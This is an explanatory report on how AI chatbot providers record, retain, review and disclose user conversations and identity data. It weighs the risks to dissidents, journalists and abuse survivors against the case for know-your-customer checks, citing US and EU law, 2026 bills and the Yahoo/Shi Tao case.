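# AI misuse monitoring and its risks to dissidents, journalists and abuse survivors

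## What AI services record and who can obtain it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' computers, so every question a user asks goes to the company that runs the chatbot, called the provider. The provider stores what the user typed and what the model answered in a prompt log, which it keeps for days at least and often for years. Providers keep these logs partly so that users can reopen past conversations and partly to catch people who use the models for fraud, hacking or violence. Some providers also verify users' identities, usually with a government ID and a live selfie. Some mark the text, images or video their models produce, so that an investigator can trace a file back to the model or account that made it.

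This kind of misuse monitoring covers everybody. The log that helps police find a man planning a shooting is stored with the logs of a dissident who wanted help with a leaflet, an official who asked how to reach a reporter safely, and a woman who asked how to leave her husband without his finding out. These last three users have harmed nobody, but they have reason to fear their logs being read by the husband, a thief, or a hostile government, meaning one that would punish a person for lawful dissent, reporting, identity or flight. People disagree about how much of that exposure is worth accepting for how much prevention, and the answer depends on what providers store, how long they keep it, and what it takes to obtain it.

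### From the keyboard to deletion

Suppose a woman who wants to leave her husband asks ChatGPT for advice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already has information about her from her account. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) says that it collects an account holder's name, contact information, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. When she sends her question, her browser also sends the date and time, the type of device, and her IP address, a number that identifies her internet connection and reveals its approximate location. If she has let the app read her phone's contacts, OpenAI also has her address book. If she had to prove her age or identity, OpenAI or a vendor working for it has received whatever she supplied.

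Lawyers divide the data that AI services record into content and non-content data. Content data is the user's prompts, the files she uploads and the model's answers. Non-content data is the rest, such as account details and IP addresses. The law protects content more strongly, on the reasonable view that people's words are the private part. For someone in hiding, however, non-content data can be more sensitive, because an IP address and a time may reveal which town she was in on a given day, whatever she asked.

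Providers can reduce the risk from stored location data a little. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes how Google broadens a user's location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a chat. But Google also lists the user's IP address, and any home or work address in their Google account, among the location information it saves with their activity. If an abuse survivor asks about nearby shelters and the answer names her city, the stored chat will also include the city.

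Her prompt next passes through automated checks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the main tools as classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When one of these flags a conversation, a trained employee or contractor reviews it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer investigation, or find a violation. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to prevent new ones. Banned users can appeal. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it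 reports the user to the police on its own initiative (a referral).

Looking for patterns over time and recognising banned people who return both require a history linked to one user, so this monitoring depends on the linkage that worries a dissident. It also affects a frightened woman who describes her husband's threats, because her account will contain violent language. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems handle intent and nuance poorly. That is sensible, but it means a stranger may well read her chat because an automated system could not classify it.

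Google's reviewers, including contractors, also read a subset of chats to judge the quality of the answers. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to contractors, and it warns users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Disconnecting a chat from the user's account removes her name from the file, but her husband's name remains if she typed it.

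How long the record lasts depends on the provider and on whether anything drew attention to it. The periods below are for consumer accounts. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and privacy policy, *How long do you store my data?* by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google's notice.

| Provider | Saved chats | When the user deletes a chat | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
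| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security and law | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or the account; no fixed limit |
| Anthropic | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete at any time | Erased within 30 days, with similar exceptions | If flagged as a violation: prompts and answers up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Copies that a person has reviewed remain | If reviewed by a person: up to 3 years |

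Anthropic can keep a chat's safety score, which is its classifier's assessment of the chat, for seven years. That can be five years longer than it keeps the chat itself. After the chat is deleted, Anthropic may still have a record that its software classified someone's conversation as a violation, but no longer have the text needed to check whether the classification was right.

How long a company keeps chats depends on the service and the user's settings. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user lets the company train its models on them. Deleting a conversation may not delete every file associated with it. OpenAI notes that a file the user saved separately in ChatGPT stays in her library until she deletes it there too.

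Providers cannot always keep to these retention periods. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the federal magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI told its users about this only on 5 June. Until the duty ended on 26 September 2025, chats that ChatGPT users deleted disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept copies because of a lawsuit in which those users had no part.

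### The legal routes to a record

The largest providers are American, so American law governs most of these records. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers data that companies hold for their customers. The paperwork police need under the Act depends on which part of the record they want.

Under the policy on government data requests that it has applied since 1 January, OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena, a court order or a warrant for non-content data, such as a name, an email address and payment details. A subpoena is a written demand for records, and a US agency can issue an administrative subpoena itself, without a judge's prior approval. The policy does not distinguish between administrative subpoenas and those that a judge has reviewed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 demands for non-content data in the first half of 2026 and 146 for content.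 A dissident might fear demands for non-content data most, because police who already have a leaflet need only the name of the person behind it.

OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content data. To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the law does require a warrant for conversations with an AI model. Courts have accepted for more than twenty years that traffic between a browser and a website counts as electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it, and they have treated search queries as contents. A prompt is much like a search query. Pfefferkorn adds that federal agents seem to agree, since the affidavit behind a warrant served on OpenAI in 2025 cites the Stored Communications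 Act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email template. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a looser policy that refers only to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant."

The Constitution may also protect chats. For decades the government has relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person who hands information to a company gives up any reasonable expectation of privacy in it. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone location data from a company, despite this doctrine (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The justices did not mention AI, but Best Lawyers reads the decision as weakening the government's best argument that chats are unprotected. The EFF, a digital rights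 group, argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as letters and email. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie were more cautious, saying that a court might be less willing to treat a chat as private if the user routes it through several plug-ins run by different companies.

Investigators can often get a warrant for chat records. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash one for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud, Best Lawyers reports. Pfefferkorn worries more about warrants that use prompts to identify the person who wrote them. In the 2025 case, agents knew some of their suspect's prompts but not his identity, so they asked OpenAI whose account had produced them. That warrant sought a single account, but a company that can find one account by its prompt can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt, and a hostile government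 would find such a list useful. OpenAI's own rules are an obstacle for now, because a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn points to earlier police demands that Google identify every phone near a crime scene. After Google began to comply, these demands grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it had none to hand over.

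Officers can make two kinds of request without first going to a judge. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, they can ask OpenAI for data without any legal process. They must explain why there is no time to obtain legal process and how the data would avert the harm, and OpenAI decides case by case whether to help. They can also make a preservation request, which requires the provider to keep a copy of an account's data while the agency seeks a subpoena or warrant. OpenAI will hold the copy for 90 days, and for another 90 on request. The agency doesn't receive the data at that point, but the copy survives even if the user deletes everything from the account during that time.

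National-security demands are the hardest for outsiders to see. With an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the US government can obtain both content and non-content data. With a National Security Letter, which the FBI issues without a judge, it can obtain limited information about who a user is. OpenAI may publish the number of such demands only as a range, which was "0-249" for the second half of 2025. Section 702 of FISA matters especially to users outside the United States because it let the government compel American providers to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, as EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) describes. It lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the government may continue surveillance under existing court orders for up to a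 year after they were issued, reportedly in March 2026.

Traditionally, a foreign government that wants a user's chats has to ask the US government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. American officials then obtain a subpoena or warrant under American law. This can take months, and it means foreign police must go through an American court to get the chats. But OpenAI also reserves the right to answer a foreign government directly if the demand would be valid and compulsory for a company in the requesting country. Disclosure must also be consistent with US law, international human rights law and norms, and OpenAI's own terms, policies and principles.

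The condition that a demand be valid under local law does not protect dissidents from a state that has made dissent a crime, because a demand for their chats is valid there. Their protection then depends mostly on human rights norms, which OpenAI's staff apply in private, though they may apply them well. An earlier version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) worded this clause the same way, but it said only that OpenAI "may" warn users before disclosing their data. OpenAI now undertakes to warn them unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency where a warning could put someone in danger.

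OpenAI Ireland, which serves European users, requires a judicially authorised order from the Irish authorities before it discloses any user data. That is stricter than the American rule for non-content data. Under its policy, police from other countries must usually go through government channels, but EU law has since created a faster route. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one EU member state can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) counts AI chatbots among the services covered and puts the maximum penalty for refusing at 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. When an order seeks content, the state where the provider or the user is located can sometimes object, for instance to protect press freedom. The protection of a journalist's source in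 the EU therefore depends partly on whether officials in a second country notice the threat to press freedom in time to object.

### Four adversaries

Legal routes to user data best suit the user's own government. An American agency can use a subpoena to learn who holds an account and a warrant to read the chats. It may also receive chats without asking, because OpenAI reserves the right to share data with authorities when it determines, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken the law or the company's terms. If a dissident lives in a country where no provider has an office, her government is foreign to the provider and must use a treaty or persuade the company to share her data. But it can also arrest her and open her phone, and then it doesn't need the provider.

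A foreign government usually seeks data about someone outside its physical reach, such as an exile or a reporter's contact abroad. It can make a request under a treaty, ask the company directly or, within the EU, use the new production order. For most of the world's users, the United States is also a foreign government, and it has unusually good access because the companies and their servers are under its jurisdiction.

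An abuser rarely needs any of this, because he may know his victim's password or share her tablet and can then read her saved chats. Her best protection is to keep a short chat history, and little else would help. Some products also have built-in features that give another person access to content or alerts. An employer who administers a business account can read its content, which matters if the abuser is also her boss. A parent who has linked a teenager's account may get an alert when the system and its reviewers detect acute distress, but the alert does not include the conversation. An abuser who is in a court case against his victim can also try a civil subpoena. OpenAI accepts these through the California courts, notifies the user before disclosure where it legally can, and may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the material from her directly (OpenAI, 2026).

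A thief or a corrupt insider bypasses legal process and can take whatever data is still stored. The retention period therefore matters most against this adversary, because data the provider has already erased cannot leak. The insider may work for an outside company, since OpenAI shares personal data with hosting companies, customer-service vendors and firms that verify age and identity. OpenAI says that reviewers see only limited user information, on secure systems and under duties of confidentiality. Those precautions make casual snooping harder, but reviewers still need access to the conversations they are assigned to read in context. Stolen records can also reach any of the other adversaries. A government that would never get a warrant can buy the records or commission the theft.

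### Three positions

Some people want providers to verify their users and keep broad records, because a company that does not know who its users are and cannot review what they asked has little chance of stopping a determined criminal or helping to find one. Others want to protect anonymous use, because they believe any store of names and prompts will eventually reach someone who should not have it and harm the people with the most to lose. A third group would verify users only where the danger is greatest and keep records without names. One way to do this is with an anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves its holder has passed a check without revealing who the holder is.

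## The case for verifying users and keeping records

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the help page for people whom the company asks for ID, summarizes the case for checking users' identities: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Supporters usually argue from banking. Banks can't recognize money launderers by sight, so the law requires them to establish who their customers are and watch for suspicious use, a duty called a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. AI models can also be very useful to criminals. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warned that future models might run sophisticated cyberattacks by themselves or help non-experts design biological weapons. By then, Brad Smith of Microsoft was already calling for KYC-style techniques in AI.

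An AI provider may be better placed than a bank to notice a crime in preparation. A man who plans a poisoning with library books and a few phone calls leaves small traces in many places, but if he plans it with a chatbot, he explains the whole problem to one company. On this view, the company should keep a record of the conversation and verify who he is.

Supporters can also argue that checks help innocent users. If a provider can't ask who is behind an account that a classifier has flagged, it can do little except close the account or ignore the flag. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson, Michael Aciman, defended the company's new privacy policy on similar grounds. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), he said that ID requests applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and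 allowed them to appeal instead of being suspended outright. An ID gives the company somebody to hold responsible, which may be enough for it to leave the account open, even though the ID doesn't prove that the user meant no harm.

### What names and logs make possible

Checks prevent misuse most simply by deterring it. Suppose a man wants a chatbot to write threatening messages to his former wife. If his account is anonymous, the worst he expects is to lose it, but if he has shown the company his passport, he has to consider that it could give his name to the police. Banking offers some evidence that such pressure works, at least on institutions. Egan and Heim recount how American regulators let banks neglect their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasive behaviour by customers. Some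 people who feel watched will hide better instead of stopping, and a hacker whose government shelters him has little reason to fear being identified.

Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. If a provider closes the account of a man who runs romance scams, he can open another with a new email address in a few minutes. If the provider requires a passport at sign-up, it can compare his with those of people it has banned, so he would need to use somebody else's. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to catch customers who pose as several different ones, and they suspect that most already try to. Banks have struggled with a similar problem, because criminals set up shell companies to hide who owns an account. But recognising banned users when they return reduces their privacy, because the provider or its vendor has to keep data from their IDs or faces.

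Long logs are most useful for detecting a harmful project that a user has spread over many innocent-looking prompts. Over three weeks, a user might ask how a certain brand of remote-access software handles logins, how to write a program that tries a list of addresses, how IT departments word their emails, and when hospitals have the fewest technicians on duty. Thousands of people have good reasons to ask any one of these questions. A reviewer who sees all four in one account may suspect a planned attack on a hospital, but a classifier that checks each chat separately probably won't detect it.

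American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days and accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A careful attacker could likewise spread his questions across several chatbots. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to catch customers who divide their work between them. Two companies could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method, to find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a 2026 bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would exempt companies that share information about AI security risks in good faith.

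This mechanism requires more extensive logs than the others, because the provider must keep the text of conversations for weeks or months. Logs that let the provider piece together a hacking plan will also let it piece together other plans. For example, a woman who is about to leave an abusive partner reveals her plan without meaning to when she asks about opening a bank account, moving a child to a new school and catching an early bus.

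After a crime, logs can show investigators what a suspect asked and on what day, and they may clear someone who asked about something else. When agents ask a provider whose account produced a prompt, as in Pfefferkorn's 2025 case, a verified account gives them a name, while an unverified one might give them only an email address and some IP addresses to trace. Investigations also tend to start late, and a provider that deletes everything within 30 days has nothing to give a detective who opens a case the following year.

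Real names matter most for evidence and deterrence. A provider can ban a returning scammer or piece together a hacking project without knowing the person's name, as long as it can tell that several accounts or prompts belong to the same person. Police, however, need to identify that person to make an arrest.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

The most detailed KYC proposals for AI concern the companies that train models. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose KYC rules on cloud companies, which rent out the large clusters of chips that training requires. The rules would apply to any customer whose project needed about as much computation as GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so in 2023 the threshold would have covered only a handful of models, though Egan and Heim expected the number to grow.

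A customer above the threshold would give the cloud company its registration details and a list of its directors. It would also give the full name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and of everyone who owned or controlled the business. The cloud company would check these against official registries, ask what the computing power was for, and keep records of which customers it had served or refused, partly to help later investigations. It would report a customer to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance by appearing on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, or refusing to explain where their money came from. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

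Egan and Heim took some care over privacy. Under their scheme, the cloud company would not look at a customer's code or data, and it already knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long because it bills for them. They also left out the computing power used to answer questions put to a finished model. Their proposal therefore only partly supports identity checks on chatbots, which would link people's names to what they wrote rather than to how much computing power they used.

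Nobody enacted the scheme as written, but the Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, including those who bought through a reseller. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and identified each account's ultimate owner. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the cloud company would also have told the department the amount of computing power needed, the training's start and end dates, and any security breaches the customer had suffered. The department could then have ordered the company to close or refuse a malicious hacker's account.

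The duty to verify applied to rented servers in general, not just those used for AI. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. A group of exiles who paid an American company to host a small news site would have had to identify themselves, even though they would never train a model.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but the department had not issued one when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on which the AI reporting duty was based. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks.

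In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of AI computing power would have had to vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report to that office. The vetting would have applied to customers for computing power, not to people with chatbot accounts. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended on 3 January 2025.

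### The bills of 2026

The bills that would apply to ordinary chatbot users are mostly meant to protect children. They would require proof of age, not identity, but a user who proves her age with a passport also reveals who she is.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) went furthest in its original form. It would have required everyone in the United States who used an AI chatbot to have an account. On the day the law took effect, providers would have had to freeze every existing account until its holder proved their age with a government ID or something equally reliable. People without identity documents, or with good reason not to show them, would have lost access to chatbots.

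The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Sen. Josh Hawley's office welcomed the vote in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Under the amended bill, only people who use AI companions would need an account and an age check, and minors could not use companions at all. The bill also accepts more kinds of proof. A provider could confirm that a user is an adult without seeing her ID, by relying on age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store. The bill requires providers to re-verify accounts only "periodically", although The Record reported that users would have to produce ID, biometric identifiers or financial data every time they talked to a companion.

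General-purpose chatbots might still fall under the amended bill. It defines a companion partly as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship with the user and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A woman who returns to ChatGPT for weeks to talk about her marriage is making emotional disclosures. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not simulating a relationship, but a cautious provider facing fines might prefer to verify every user.

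Several other bills would require age checks or a parent's involvement. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's tracker listed those below as introduced, unless the table gives a later stage. It also listed the GUARD Act as only introduced, three months after the committee vote, so some of the others may have advanced too.

| Bill | What a user would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, as amended | Proof of adulthood, to use an AI companion | Through committee; no Senate vote yet |
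| CHAT Act | Proof of age, to use a chatbot | Introduced |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Some assurance of age, to use a companion chatbot | Introduced |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Proof of age, to use a chatbot | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | A family account for children; a parent's verifiable consent for teenagers | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | For chatbots, nothing; providers must tell minors that they are talking to an AI | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |
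| Senator Warner's package | Nothing | Introduced |

The House approved the KIDS Act by a wide margin, but its future in the Senate is unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals of its own, some of them about chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass federal age verification and other online safety measures. Free speech groups objected.

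Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package, set out in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), deals with matters such as data centres, worker retraining and abusive images rather than identifying chatbot users. Its main security bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models at least 21 days before release. It would also create a public registry of models, but not of their users. The AI AGENT Act, which covers software agents that shop or post on a person's behalf, comes closest to an identity rule. CyberScoop describes it as a way for people to establish that a human owns the agent. The check would apply to agents acting on somebody else's platform, and nobody would need to pass it to ask a chatbot a question. Warner does, however, co-sponsor the GUARD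 Act.

In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), King & Spalding considered Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. The other bills are also short of time, because any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### How Anthropic checks a user

No federal law yet requires Claude's users to prove who they are, but Anthropic began asking some of them to do so in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted the company as limiting the checks to a "small number of cases". A new privacy policy that followed on 8 July allows Anthropic to request a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie, and a facial geometry template (measurements that software can use to recognise a face).

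Anthropic says it may ask users for verification when they try to access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. It doesn't specify the capabilities. This list is broader than what Aciman described in June, since a routine check could apply to someone whose account hasn't been flagged.

The user then needs a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Persona Identities, which verifies people for other businesses, runs the check. The user photographs the document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona's software compares the face with the document and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Someone verifying an organisation also enters its legal name, address and registration number. If the check fails, the user can try again several times and then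 contact Anthropic through a form. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs, student cards, expired documents and temporary paper IDs. Rejecting these makes forgery harder, but it will also turn away a refugee with temporary papers or a woman whose husband withholds her passport.

Persona collects images of the user's ID and face and stores them on its own systems. Anthropic says that it doesn't copy or store the images, but its staff can view the records through Persona's platform when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides what Persona may do with the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic's help page gives no retention period. An earlier version of the page described Persona as processing the data on Anthropic's behalf and under its instructions. The current version says that Anthropic's "fraud prevention partners" may use the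 data only to provide and support verification and fraud prevention.

Storing chats and account details with Anthropic and passports with Persona helps protect users from thieves, because someone who breaks into one company's systems may get one set of records but not the other. It protects them much less from a government, because Anthropic will disclose verification data when valid legal process requires it. An investigator could then obtain both the chats and the passport and link them.

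Biometric Update reports that Persona also supplies age verification for ChatGPT and facial age estimation for the gaming platform Roblox. A person who avoids linking her accounts on different services may therefore have given images of her face to the same vendor more than once. SC Media reports that users have criticised how long Persona keeps data. They also object to its links with Peter Thiel, who has invested in Persona as well as in Anthropic.

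A provider can also learn more from an ID check than it needs to know. In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they completed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on the Russian news site Meduza, describes a paying subscriber who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and lost access immediately after submitting a passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published rules don't exclude Russian citizens.

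Nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions. One user in Georgia shared a message saying that the company had found many signals of policy violations and that its staff had confirmed them, but Tech Times UK could not authenticate it. Even so, the complaints point to a problem for supporters of broad verification. Many Russians living abroad left because they oppose their government, and a passport check links them to the state they fled. Without the check, Anthropic might not have known the nationality of a customer in New Zealand.

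### OpenAI's checks and the commercial objection

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have been able to verify their organisation since April 2025, and they must do so to use some of the more advanced models and features. Someone from the organisation shows a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned developer to return repeatedly under new company names. For people who use ChatGPT directly, OpenAI mainly checks their age. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18, and an adult it misjudges can correct the mistake through Persona, usually with a selfie.

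An age check exposes a user less than Anthropic's check if it reveals only that she is an adult. OpenAI's organisation check is closer to the KYC rules for cloud companies because OpenAI asks a business to name someone responsible. Anthropic asks individuals for proof of identity on a consumer service, where people are most likely to have typed something private.

Sceptics suspect that the companies mainly want to protect their own business. A competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and an ID check makes that harder. The timing gives the suspicion some support, since OpenAI introduced its organisation checks less than three months after saying it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had copied its models in this way. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*,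 however, places Anthropic's checks in the context of growing abuse by cybercriminals and emerging regulation.

Supporters can concede much of this. Banks did not adopt customer checks out of public spirit either, and many filed their reports only after being fined. A company that copies models also behaves much like a fraud ring, using many accounts, false names and automated questions, so a system that catches one will often catch the other. Checks also cost a provider money because some customers will leave when asked for a passport, so a provider that wanted only to please its customers would probably not ask for one.

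But the motive affects whom a company checks. If Anthropic mostly fears that rivals will copy its models, it will want ID from heavy users of its best models and from people with links to countries where those rivals operate. If it mostly fears violence, it will want ID from people who ask about weapons or a particular victim. Its published triggers for ID checks are too vague to show which policy it follows. People who support identity checks for safety therefore have good reason to want the triggers to be specific and public. A Russian exile in Auckland could then find out whether her questions or her nationality put her account at risk.

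## The case for anonymous use

Publishing its triggers would at least tell the exile in Auckland when to expect a passport check. Civil-liberties groups would rather she never faced one. They worry less about a company's motives than about the record it creates, because the record can outlast the reason for keeping it. Once a provider has linked a name to a set of conversations, an official can demand the link, a thief or a bribed employee can take it, and a court can put it to a use that nobody had in mind. In December 2025, for example, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing lawyers in a copyright case, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

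The government can also change after a user's conversation with an AI. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT in 2026 how to organise a legal strike, and by 2029 a new government treats strike organisers as saboteurs. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, so the conversation may still exist. He had little choice but to judge the risk by the government in power when he asked.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, applies this reasoning to ID checks for chatbots. Chatbots are starting to replace search engines as the main way people find information, so ID checks would attach a name to much of what people read. The group expects self-censorship at best and retaliation against dissenters at worst. It also points out that age-verification companies have already leaked the private information of thousands of people. EFF argues that online checks differ from showing a driving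 licence to a shop clerk, who can glance at it and hand it back, because the online customer has to upload personal data and may leave a lasting record of the visit.

Dissidents who cannot safely show ID may have to go without AI services that require it. When OpenAI began asking developers for government ID, *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025) objected that the rule made activists living under authoritarian governments choose between the newest models and their own safety. The Human Rights Foundation, which publishes the newsletter and supports these activists, expects those governments to ask OpenAI for user data, as they have asked other large companies.

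### The right to work out what one thinks

David Kaye, the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on freedom of expression, made the fullest legal version of the argument before ChatGPT existed, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015), which examined encryption and anonymity. He started from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 168 states had joined. Article 19 protects opinion and expression separately. Governments may restrict expression for a few purposes, such as national security or the rights of others, but they may not restrict opinion at all.

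Kaye read the right to hold an opinion as including the right to form one. People once formed opinions in their heads or in private conversation, but now they leave traces in drafts, search histories and files that companies keep for years. He therefore thought mass surveillance might interfere with a right that allows no exceptions.

Chatbots fit this argument better than anything that existed in 2015. The treaty's negotiators wanted to protect a person's freedom to develop an opinion "by way of reasoning", and someone who spends an evening arguing with Claude about whether her country's war is just is doing that. It is hard to see how a security reason could excuse a government for punishing her over the transcript. But a man who asks the same chatbot how to poison his brother isn't forming an opinion in any sense worth protecting, and a provider can't tell the two conversations apart without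 having a person read both or running a classifier on them.

Kaye applied the human rights law test for restrictions on expression. A clear, public law must authorise the restriction, its purpose must be one the treaty allows, and it must be necessary and proportionate. "Necessary" means more than useful or reasonable. A government has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and it has the most to prove when a measure affects large numbers of people who threaten nobody. Kaye concluded that states should not make people identify themselves as a condition of using online services. The original GUARD Act, which would have made every American chatbot user open an account and prove their age, would have struggled to pass this test.

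He also opposed laws that make telecoms companies store records of everyone's activity. He wrote that these laws had "inevitably resulted in the State having everyone's digital footprint" and that they gave thieves more to steal.

Kaye accepted that terrorists, drug dealers and bullies also hide behind anonymity. He answered that police have plenty of other tools, such as wiretaps, location tracking and ordinary surveillance, and that governments had rarely shown a case in which they also needed to restrict anonymity. This is probably the weakest part of the argument for AI, because a wiretap won't catch someone who plans an attack alone with a chatbot and never calls anyone.

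The report also has limited force against companies. It isn't binding, and Kaye addressed it mainly to governments, though he said companies should permit anonymous communication and reconsider policies that restrict it. When Anthropic asks for a passport of its own accord, no state has restricted the user's anonymity. Courts have not treated anonymity as absolute either. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down that country's real-name law in 2012, but the European Court of Human Rights allows limits on anonymity where a legitimate aim requires them.

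### Yahoo and Shi Tao

The best known of the real cases that civil-liberties groups can cite began with an email. On 20 April 2004, editors at *Contemporary Business News* in the Chinese city of Changsha discussed a secret government memorandum that warned the press about democracy activists before the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Shi Tao, a journalist at the paper, took notes and that night emailed an outline from his personal Yahoo account to a New York-based website. The site published it under the name "198964", after the date of the massacre, as Human Rights Watch's *Appendix III* recounts.

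Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau wrote to Yahoo's Chinese office to ask for the account's IP address, its log-on history and the contents of several weeks of email (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2007). The IP address was enough to find the sender's workplace. The court relied on Yahoo's data to match the address, at 11.32 on the night of the email, to the newspaper's telephone number and street address, according to the verdict quoted in *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005) by CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China.

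Security police took Shi from his home in November 2004. The authorities suspended his lawyer's licence before the trial, and in April 2005 the court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for divulging state secrets abroad. The authorities released him on 23 August 2013, fifteen months early, according to CECC's *Chinese Authorities Release Journalist and Democracy Advocate Shi Tao Early* (2013).

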